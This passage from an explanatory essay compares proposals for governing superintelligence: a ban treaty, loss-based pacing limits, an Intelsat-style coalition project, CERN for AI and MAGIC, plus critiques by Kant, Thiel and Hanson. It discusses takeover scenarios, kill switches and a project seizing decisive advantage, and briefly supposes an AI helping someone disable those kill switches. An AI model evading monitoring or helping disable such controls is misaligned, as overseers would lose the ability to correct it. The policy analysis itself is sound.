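The agreement has no expiry date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A former member could still be attacked if it tried to build ASI, and so could a country that never signed. States would keep their armies and a formal right to leave, but they could not escape the ban, so the plan is closer to Saint-Pierre's irrevocable alliance than to an ordinary treaty.

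Such terms can fail, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. One proposed stronger guarantee is for China and the United States to install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Another option is a chip that stops working unless several countries keep renewing its licence.

The ban would also be hard to lift. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods would work on ASI. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. But since amendments need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after most experts thought the danger had passed. A review conference every three years would add some pressure but could not overrule the council.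 The draft therefore carries some risk of locking in a bad rule, even without creating a world government.

Scher and colleagues don't expect states to sign their proposed agreement right away. An appendix illustrates how states could work up to it, without recommending that particular path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other about large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the bans and test ways to inspect chips, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth. The world would then use the time gained to work on making ASI safe, and might eventually build it.

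Earlier arms agreements developed in a similar way, and the first steps require so little that they are worth taking even if nothing follows. But the authors also argue that verification gets harder with every year of progress, so a sequence that takes a decade could finish too late.

### The authors' list of costs

Scher and colleagues list five costs themselves:

- The world would forgo some beneficial AI.
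- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Inspections might leak sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would lose money.
- Governments could misuse some of the new powers for authoritarian ends.

On the last point, they claim that the current course is much riskier. They expect that if a private company builds an ASI that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would prevent this and give governments time to build better institutions. They add that the powers in their draft are not entirely new, since the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. Narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries would further reduce the danger.

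The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. It assumes an ASI that obeys someone, but the main argument for the treaty is that nobody knows how to build an ASI that does. Someone unsure whether ASI can be controlled can accept both arguments, although someone certain that it can't has little reason to fear its owners. The draft also leaves existing models available, and a government could use them for surveillance while its new agencies tracked researchers and chips. The authors compare their treaty with an unregulated race but say much less about whether it would be safer, in this respect, than strong national laws.

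Scher and colleagues consider several less demanding plans. A later pause might start after models have already become dangerous, and would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training. A five-year pause might be long enough, but they would rather prepare for decades. Some companies hope that early AGI will solve alignment for them. Scher and colleagues reply that such systems may be unaligned, and that models capable enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous. They also doubt that better defences would keep up with every new weapon AI might help to invent.

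The paper also considers a harsher plan, in which states destroy the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The paper rejects this plan because the benefits of existing AI are, in its view, worth the shorter warning time that comes with keeping the chips.

### Treaties that pace or license development

Other proposals would let development continue under control. In an early example, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. This body would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deployed and secured their systems. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how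 fast AI capability grows each year, but did not name a rate. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and national governments could follow.

OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" argues against a halt. It says that because the benefits are so large, the cost of building superintelligence is falling and the number of developers is growing, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

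Pacing AI development with a yearly limit requires much of the same surveillance as a ban, so the need for surveillance is a weaker objection to a ban than it looks. Inspectors would have to find the chips in either case to be sure that nobody is secretly breaking the rules. Licensing and banning also overlap, since MIRI's draft in effect licenses training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The main advantage of pacing is political, because states might be more willing to sign if they continued to get better AI. However, they would need a trustworthy measure of capability and would have to agree repeatedly on when to take the next step.

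In November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model assigns a probability *p* to each fragment of text (a token) that actually comes next. Its loss over *N* tokens is the average

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power L. With a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

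Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

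States may have little time to choose a limit. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster, as Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

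In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, whereas in 2023 they had stressed how hard and risky it would be to stop. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also did not mention a role for government. Hours earlier, Amodei had called for legislation to slow frontier AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

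One advantage of perplexity over a compute threshold is that it reflects more efficient pretraining methods, which lower the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published his own company's loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good outputs. His examples appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, alongside scores from Anthropic's index of general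 capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these four OpenAI models, but o3 and o1 are more capable. A limit on how low a model's loss may go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before either of them.

Kaplan also thinks companies could shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test, and that a cap on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers possibly more dangerous. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) mentions a related worry that companies would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

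Comparing companies is also difficult. Each tests on its own code, so Kaplan compares only the trends. Token size matters too, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose one company's software divides a program into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 1,500. Two models that predict the whole program equally well would have the same total loss, but the second company's average loss per token would be a third lower. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing average loss per token would make its models look closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared test would correct for differences in token size, though someone independent would have to keep the test secret.

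Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also favours placing outside evaluators inside the companies. This approach is probably a better way to judge a model than any single number, but it would be harder to write into a treaty, because rival governments can count chips more easily than they can agree on how well a model evades monitoring.

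So far these proposals are for companies, and limits that companies adopt do not bind a Chinese competitor or a government laboratory. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, the engineer Philippe Fauchet (2026) proposes that the leading companies first agree on limits and how to verify them, then take the agreement to Washington, Beijing, Brussels and other capitals. This would give diplomats a concrete proposal to negotiate, but the companies would have written the first draft of the rules that restrict them.

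## The case for one international AI project

Some people would rather have states run an AI laboratory together than use a treaty to monitor other people's laboratories. They argue that governments building advanced AI together would have less reason to race each other and could decide jointly what to build and how fast. Some developers also like the idea of cooperating. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he would probably advocate a pause if every other big company were willing. He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

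Forethought has worked out the most detailed version of this case. In its note on world government, it argues that the first AGI project might end up governing the world. If so, who owns the project matters a great deal.

### How an AGI project could become a government

Forethought assumes that developers can make an AGI do what they intend. The project must then decide what the AGI should do. It can write a constitution for the AGI, but someone has to settle unclear cases and approve changes. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI built.

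If AGI sped up AI research enough to produce ASI soon afterwards (an "intelligence explosion"), the board would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought imagines, in a scenario it admits is speculative, the project automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very quickly, disarming other countries without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from building ASI. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

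How likely this is depends on three conditions. AI capabilities have to rise so fast that rivals have no time to respond, and keep rising for long enough to make the lead enormous. The progress also has to be concentrated, meaning that the project doesn't need outsiders such as foreign chipmakers. If AI progress needed new foreign chip factories every year, the board would have to keep bargaining with the countries that owned them. Forethought thinks the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

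Who builds the AGI also affects how likely the builder is to end up in charge. A private company is least likely to, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. Only other countries could restrain a government's project. A coalition of governments would be even harder to restrain, since it would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and might include the whole chip supply chain.

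This is awkward because Forethought also recommends a coalition. It reasons that if a world government may emerge anyway, several countries should own it. Someone who thinks a world government is avoidable could instead conclude that AGI should stay with companies, which governments can still overpower. Forethought expects that governments would seize a successful company's project anyway, but hastily and without involving their allies.

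### Six features of a safer project

Forethought argues that the prospect of a world government makes six features more desirable:

- Governments lead the project. A company might align its AGI to its chief executive, who could then ignore the board and the shareholders.
- Several governments take part, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it.
- The members are democracies, and not all the countries of the world.
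- The arrangement is explicitly interim. Designing a government for a world with ASI is very hard, and people may do it better later, with AI to help them.
- Each country has a fixed, weighted vote. Under one person, one vote, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or raising children in artificial wombs. Under one country, one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States.
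- Countries outside the project receive major benefits, and credible reassurance that it will not violate their sovereignty.

Forethought calls these implications "weakly held". It does not claim that the features are desirable overall, since there may be stronger reasons against them. For example, putting governments in charge might concentrate power more than leaving AGI to companies, or make an accident more likely if governments turn out to be less competent. Forethought does not currently plan to take most of this work further (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

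A footnote uses a simple model to illustrate the value of having several governments. If any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do so, the probability that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one leader, 4% for two and 0.16% for four. This assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently, but authoritarian movements often spread between countries, so the real risk is probably higher. Having several governments also helps only if *n* is large, and *n* could be close to 1 if one country controlled most of the votes and computers.

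### Whom a coalition of democracies would represent

Forethought's most practical reason for a coalition of democracies is that a global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and pressing for one might lead the country to build AGI alone.

Forethought also suggests that a worldwide electorate might be more open to dictatorship. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of military rule or of a strong leader, against 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Pew Research Center's report on the survey, *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), gives 31% for all 24 countries. Pew's figure is the median across countries, while Forethought probably weighted countries by population, which would explain the difference. India, where 85% approved of at least one of these systems, has about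 two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries and raises the weighted figure considerably.

The survey is weak evidence for excluding dictatorships, because Pew did not survey China or Russia. Support for authoritarian rule was highest in India, Indonesia and Mexico, which all hold contested elections. The United States, which would dominate the coalition, was about average at 32% (Balachandran, *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism*). People who approve of a strong leader in an interview may not want to abolish democracy. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, Greece, Israel and Spain were the only countries where at least 1% suggested replacing it.

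Forethought's remaining argument counts the people represented. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), it says, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one. The countries it considers likely members have about 750 million people, which gives

log₁₀(750 million ÷ 1) ≈ 8.9

log₁₀(8 billion ÷ 750 million) ≈ 1.0

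This treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, so replacing a dictator with a committee of ten would be worth as much as bringing in the nine-tenths of humanity outside the coalition. But if each person counts equally, the result reverses, because including the rest of the world adds over 7 billion people and forming the coalition adds only 750 million.

Forethought counts in this way because it cares about moral diversity, which makes it more likely that at least some of those in charge are thoughtful. Diversity probably has diminishing returns, since a random hundred million people would hold almost every moral view that 8 billion hold, but a group of rich allies is not a random sample. People also want a vote to protect their own interests, which a foreigner who shares their opinions cannot do for them.

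It also matters that governments would make the decisions. Going from one government to nine, the number of founders in Forethought's full plan, is an increase of about 0.95 orders of magnitude. Going from nine to all 193 members of the United Nations adds about 1.3 more, so by this measure admitting the remaining countries is the larger step. Feasibility is a much better argument for the coalition than the survey or the arithmetic.

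### Intelsat

Forethought's model for an international AI project is Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global system of communications satellites. The United States led this technology in the early 1960s and could have built a system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US chose an international system to gain prestige over the Soviet Union, win influence in developing countries and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The US negotiated with a small group of allies, and they signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress authorized the system. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

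Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%. Its share fell as other countries joined, but the rules kept it from going below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States needed the support of some Europeans. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members agreed unanimously on most things.

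The Europeans accepted American control partly because the agreements promised a renegotiation, and everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, lost that role by 1979. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of the business, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

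The United States negotiated away its majority in Intelsat on schedule, which is good evidence that interim terms can work. But other countries were catching up in satellite technology at the time. If AGI widened the US lead, as the argument about world government supposes, the United States would have more bargaining power at the renegotiation than at the start. Forethought accepts that it might then be less willing to give up influence. Intelsat also had no means of stopping its competitors, whereas a project with ASI might be able to stop its own.

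Forethought mentions other differences. AGI matters more to the military, which would make the United States more reluctant to share it. But the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its AI chips, so some of its partners would have more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the full plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build AGI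 and eventually ASI. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% of the equity would go to countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, as Forethought intends. According to its overview of the series, the plan gets most of the benefits of an international project by giving allies influence over only a few decisions.

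Those few decisions include what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and when to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to win over five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block a decision.

The requirement for the founders' agreement is important because companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, slightly more than two-thirds. But the draft treaty at the end of the plan mentions only the share of votes, not the founders' agreement. The omission is easy to fix, but if it remains, the allies might have no veto.

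The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, if this is technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

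Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them. This threshold is a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and it already looks too high, because it would have exempted most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. The project could lower the threshold, and would probably have to before it began.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower monopoly, covering only large training runs aimed at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or help make things like engineered pathogens. Companies could still build other kinds of AI, and governments would subsidize systems for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements between rivals. This would give outsiders less reason to race and the industry less reason to object. However, a general-purpose model good enough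 at programming and forecasting may also be good at AI research. Forethought adds that others might be able to modify a permitted model into a prohibited one.

### CERN for AI and MAGIC

Other proposals are named after CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for instruments that none would build alone. The think tank Chatham House points out that CERN is better insulated from political pressure than a national laboratory, because its founding convention gives it legal immunities and direct funding from governments.

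"CERN for AI" means very different things to different people. The Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Some would test other people's models, and some would build their own. In Europe the phrase often refers to industrial policy. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency, partly to revive European technology. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that such an institution would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. This might be good for Europe, but it would add another competitor to the AI race.

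Brundage describes a more ambitious version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing coalition of companies and countries would first build data centres secure enough to keep AI models from being stolen, then pool its safety research and agree on a plan for scaling up. After that, it would combine its computing power to build AI far beyond human level, and finally distribute the benefits. The order matters because a coalition that pooled its capabilities first would create something a reckless outsider could steal. Brundage is unsure whether the project should do any military work.

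The strictest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would allow only one institution in the world, MAGIC, to develop advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC's own computers, perhaps located in Singapore, would be cut off from the internet, and researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it failed. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, whose results all members would share.

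| Proposal | Who builds advanced AI | What others may build |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Companies hired by a US-led coalition | Models below 10²⁷ FLOP, or larger ones with approval |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A growing coalition of countries and companies | Unspecified, but the coalition should end up far ahead |
| Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC | One secure facility, or a small network of laboratories | Nothing above about 10²⁴ FLOP |
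| CFG's CERN for AI | A European public institution | Anything the law allows |

MAGIC is close to the ban Miotti now campaigns for, with one exception. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether MAGIC is politically feasible, though they suggest the United States and a few other countries could start with national moratoria.

Governments have so far shown more interest in using advanced AI together than in building it jointly. In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to apply "Super Intelligence" to science and give researchers more access to computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). The September call for control of frontier AI, which the Dutch government published, asked for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

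### Objections and replies

A joint project would still build the technology that supporters of a ban fear. Forethought assumes that alignment is achievable, but if it is not, having nine owners instead of one would not make an ASI safer. Supporters of the project reply that if it were far ahead of its rivals, it could slow down without being overtaken. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. Under its plan, the project would gain that lead by making training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which Forethought concedes would bring AGI sooner. Accepting earlier AGI in exchange for the chance to pause is reasonable if a few months of safety work would be enough, but terrible if alignment takes decades.

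To keep their lead, both MAGIC and the Intelsat plan would also need a limit on outsiders' training runs and some way to verify it, which is most of what a treaty needs. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* concludes that states should agree on red lines first and then create an inspectorate. Its author thinks that the safest kind of CERN, a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, is unrealistic, and that the realistic kind would be a new laboratory two or three generations behind. Some proposals combine a joint project with agreements between states. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a shared training facility alongside a monitoring agency, with chip imports restricted to countries that accept verified rules. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start a US-led project with a pilot, merge the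 remaining projects into it later and leave agreements with adversaries until last.

That order makes excluded countries' response in the meantime more important. Forethought acknowledges that fear of a world government could drive them to steal the model, neglect safety to catch up or bomb the data centres. To discourage this, it proposes that excluded countries that stop training frontier models get access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

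These terms are not generous to China. Half of the 10% set aside for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half by population, which would give China roughly 1% of the equity unless it bought more. The promise is a bigger problem, because nobody could enforce it if the project gained a decisive strategic advantage. The offer would be more convincing if outsiders could inspect the project or hold some of the kill switches, but the United States might not accept that.

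Finally, whoever captured the project would have the world's most capable AI and no rival. Brundage replies that having the technology in one place does not require giving one group power over it. He would seek wider approval for higher-stakes decisions and let randomly chosen people make some of them. Votes and kill switches should work well against a government that tries to take over before the AI is very powerful, but they would be much less reliable afterwards, especially if the AI could help someone disable them.

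A joint international project to build AGI would probably have more internal checks than a project run by the United States alone. But companies competing under the law would also check one another, and a monopoly would remove that competition. Forethought tentatively prefers the joint project, but names concentration of power as one of its main hesitations when comparing it with well-regulated private development.

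## The case against any central authority

Many people who worry about ASI worry even more about whoever would have the power to stop it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, argues that a global pause probably could not achieve its goals. It adds that even a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions that enforced it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

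A philosopher, an investor, an economist and the US government have each given a different reason for refusing such institutions.

### Kant on universal monarchy

In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant granted that independent neighbouring states are always in a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting. He still preferred this to a "universal monarchy", in which one power outgrows the others and absorbs them. He argued that a government's laws lose their influence as it expands. The result is "a soulless despotism" that destroys "the seed of good" and finally sinks into anarchy, so its subjects eventually lose peace as well as freedom.

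Kant thought every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, but that differences of language and religion prevent this. These differences also give people pretexts for war, but he hoped that as cultures developed and grew closer, they would agree on a peace based on a balance between states and "their most vigorous competition".

Kant also argues for a world state in the same essay. He says reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals have done, and live under coercive laws in a state of nations that would eventually include the whole earth. He settles for a voluntary alliance because states would refuse anything more. He also defines despotism as rule by an executive that makes the laws it carries out. His charge of despotism would therefore apply to a conqueror, but might not apply to a world republic with a separate legislature and executive.

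Laws presumably weakened with distance because an eighteenth-century ruler could not see what was happening in a remote province. A government with AI surveillance and AI police might not have this problem. That makes Kant's 1795 prediction of collapse less convincing, but it also means that a despotic world government might last.

Kant admitted that under his alliance there would always be a danger of war. He could accept this because people usually survive wars, but he knew that a war of extermination was possible and wrote that it would bring perpetual peace only "over the vast graveyard of the human race". If uncontrolled ASI would be just as final, an arrangement that only makes disasters rarer may not be enough. But Kant also called despotism the graveyard of freedom, and he gave no rule for choosing between extermination and despotism.

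### Thiel on fear

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks a world dictatorship would come to power through fear of catastrophe. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he used the Christian idea of the Antichrist to mean a person or system that unites the world under one state. More than a century ago, the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson both wrote fiction about such a ruler. Thiel says neither properly explained how the ruler took over; he gives hypnotic speeches and people submit. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb provides the explanation, because a ruler can now win by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising safety.

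Thiel's modern example is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Thiel says that if preventing catastrophe requires extremely effective global policing, stopping dangerous AI means someone has to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Nothing outside a world state could check it, and he compares it to an East Germany that nobody could leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same point about leaving, and adds that voters, who often know little about their national government, would find a global one even harder to judge.

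Thiel wants people to worry about both dangers, but much more about the world state, because "no one's worried about it". This is a poor way to rank them, because a neglected danger deserves more attention than it gets but may still be the smaller of the two. His better argument is that halting technology has political dangers of its own. Without growth, he expects people to fight over a fixed amount of wealth, which would push societies towards autocracy.

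In a 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, Thiel claimed that some regulators already govern the world in practice. He said that other countries defer to the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors, so a company could not simply build a new type of reactor in Argentina, because nobody would trust the Argentine regulators. He also said that without AI "there's just nothing going on" in technology. If he is right, strict worldwide regulation of AI would stop almost the only technological progress left.

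Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the historical side of the argument in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in 2025. They discuss *One World or None?*, a 1946 film whose narrator demands worldwide control of atomic energy and presents it as a choice between life and death. Thiel and Wolfe rename the options "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and reply that a Christian should choose neither. Much of their evidence comes from fiction, which makes the fear of world government vivid but does not show that it is realistic. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion to frighten the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government. In the Japanese series *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses old technology.

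Their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. It warns of a "totalitarian peace and safety" before the end of the world, but mentions AI only once, in a list of things young people fear. The slogan "peace and safety" comes from a biblical verse in which people say it just before sudden destruction, so it suits those who dismiss warnings about AI at least as well as those who give them.

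Governments do use emergencies to gain power, but 1946 is a bad example for Thiel. Fear of the bomb was intense then, yet no world government followed, because states did not want to give up their armies. Fear of AI has so far led only to declarations and talks, which suggests that it is less politically powerful than he thinks, although a real disaster could change that.

The main reply to Thiel is that a limited treaty is not a government. Kant likewise distinguished his alliance from a world state. The Association of Catholics in Ireland's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires* makes a similar reply to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who identified a universal world order with the Antichrist. It argues that nations can unite and limit their sovereignty without forming a centralized world state. Schmitt is one of Thiel's main influences, according to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*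 (2026).

Thiel doesn't reject all treaties. He told the Hoover Institution that trade agreements are acceptable if the negotiators don't believe in free trade, because such negotiators will hold out for better terms. By the same reasoning, sceptics of global governance should negotiate an AI treaty instead of boycotting it.

How well this reply works depends on the treaty. MIRI's draft would leave small training runs unmonitored, which is far less intrusive than watching every keystroke. But it would also provide for tracking researchers and allow members to attack a country that had never signed. If better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would need to look in many more places, and Thiel's description would become more accurate.

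Thiel's critics also point to his business interests. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Thiel has backed dozens of AI companies, and Palantir has government contracts for surveillance and data analysis. Lichtenberg adds that if regulators are helping the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. None of this refutes Thiel's argument, and companies that ask for regulation have interests of their own.

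Thiel has another objection, which is easier to answer. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, he accused Pope Leo XIV of "working for the Chinese Communists", according to the National Catholic Reporter, because the pope's call for AI regulation might slow the United States but not China. This is a reason to reject rules that bind only one country, but a verified treaty that bound both would address it.

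### Hanson on stagnation

The economist Robin Hanson worries that a world government would decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares systems that improve over time with systems that deteriorate. Large computer programs deteriorate because each change tends to make their parts more interdependent, so the next change takes more work. Eventually the owners scrap the program and write a new one. Hanson thinks that legal systems, individual firms and empires age in similar ways.

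Industries with many competing firms seem to keep innovating even as individual firms grow old. A world government would have no competitors to replace it. Its officials could spend more effort on internal conflicts, suppress dissent more freely and entrench themselves, and a bad decision would affect the whole world. Hanson offers this as one consideration among many and leaves open whether global governance is more like a firm or an industry.

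Hanson's main example is nuclear power, where he thinks strict and globally coordinated regulation raised costs and held the industry back. If one country regulates a useful technology out of existence, others should be keen to exploit it. In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson suggests that they don't because regulators everywhere follow a consensus among well-connected elites, and a regulator who departs from it gets more of the blame if something goes wrong. He sees the same pattern in aviation, radio spectrum, human cloning and the response to Covid-19. If he is right, the world already has something a little like Bostrom's singleton of shared norms, and a formal authority would strengthen it.

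AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives some support to the case against a central authority. It reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules until new plants became uneconomical, and that this seems to have affected research worldwide, although the rules applied only in the United States. It also says that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970.

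There are other explanations. Hanson mentions that the major powers may have pressed other countries to limit nuclear power because it is closely related to nuclear weapons. Few countries could afford to develop their own reactors anyway. One reader of his blog replied that aircraft rules usually follow accidents, after pressure from victims' families and lawyers, and that regulators might reasonably converge on good practice.

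National policies have also varied more than Hanson's theory suggests. France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. During the pandemic, Sweden avoided a general lockdown, and in 2021 Britain deliberately infected volunteers in a challenge trial, a method Hanson had described as rejected everywhere.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown in economic growth comes from regulation. Cochrane (2020), an economist who recommended both of Hanson's posts on the subject, is attracted to that explanation because governments could repeal bad rules. But he also cites research by Nick Bloom and colleagues, who found that new ideas take more and more effort to discover. If that is the main cause, repealing rules would help much less, AI that can do research would be more valuable, and banning it would do more harm.

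The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on safety. Countries can learn from a reactor accident because most people survive it. A failed experiment with ASI might leave nobody to learn from it, so competition between approaches would not select the safe ones in time. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, one reader asked Hanson how likely he thinks human extinction is and how much it matters. According to this reader, Hanson has repeatedly suggested that humanity's descendants will probably be AIs, and that people should regard them as descendants. Someone who accepts that has less reason to want a halt than someone who thinks a world without humans would be a disaster.

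Hanson has since argued, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, that a competent world government is more worrying than a decaying one. He thinks a world government of any existing type would probably be incompetent and short-lived, but one that used futarchy might not be. Futarchy is his proposal for choosing policies with betting markets that forecast how well each policy would achieve an agreed goal. If that goal were to preserve the government and keep residents happy, the government could be very good at preventing rivals while humanity slowly dwindled. AI advisers might make a government equally competent, so a bad world government can't be relied on to decay.

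### The US government's refusal

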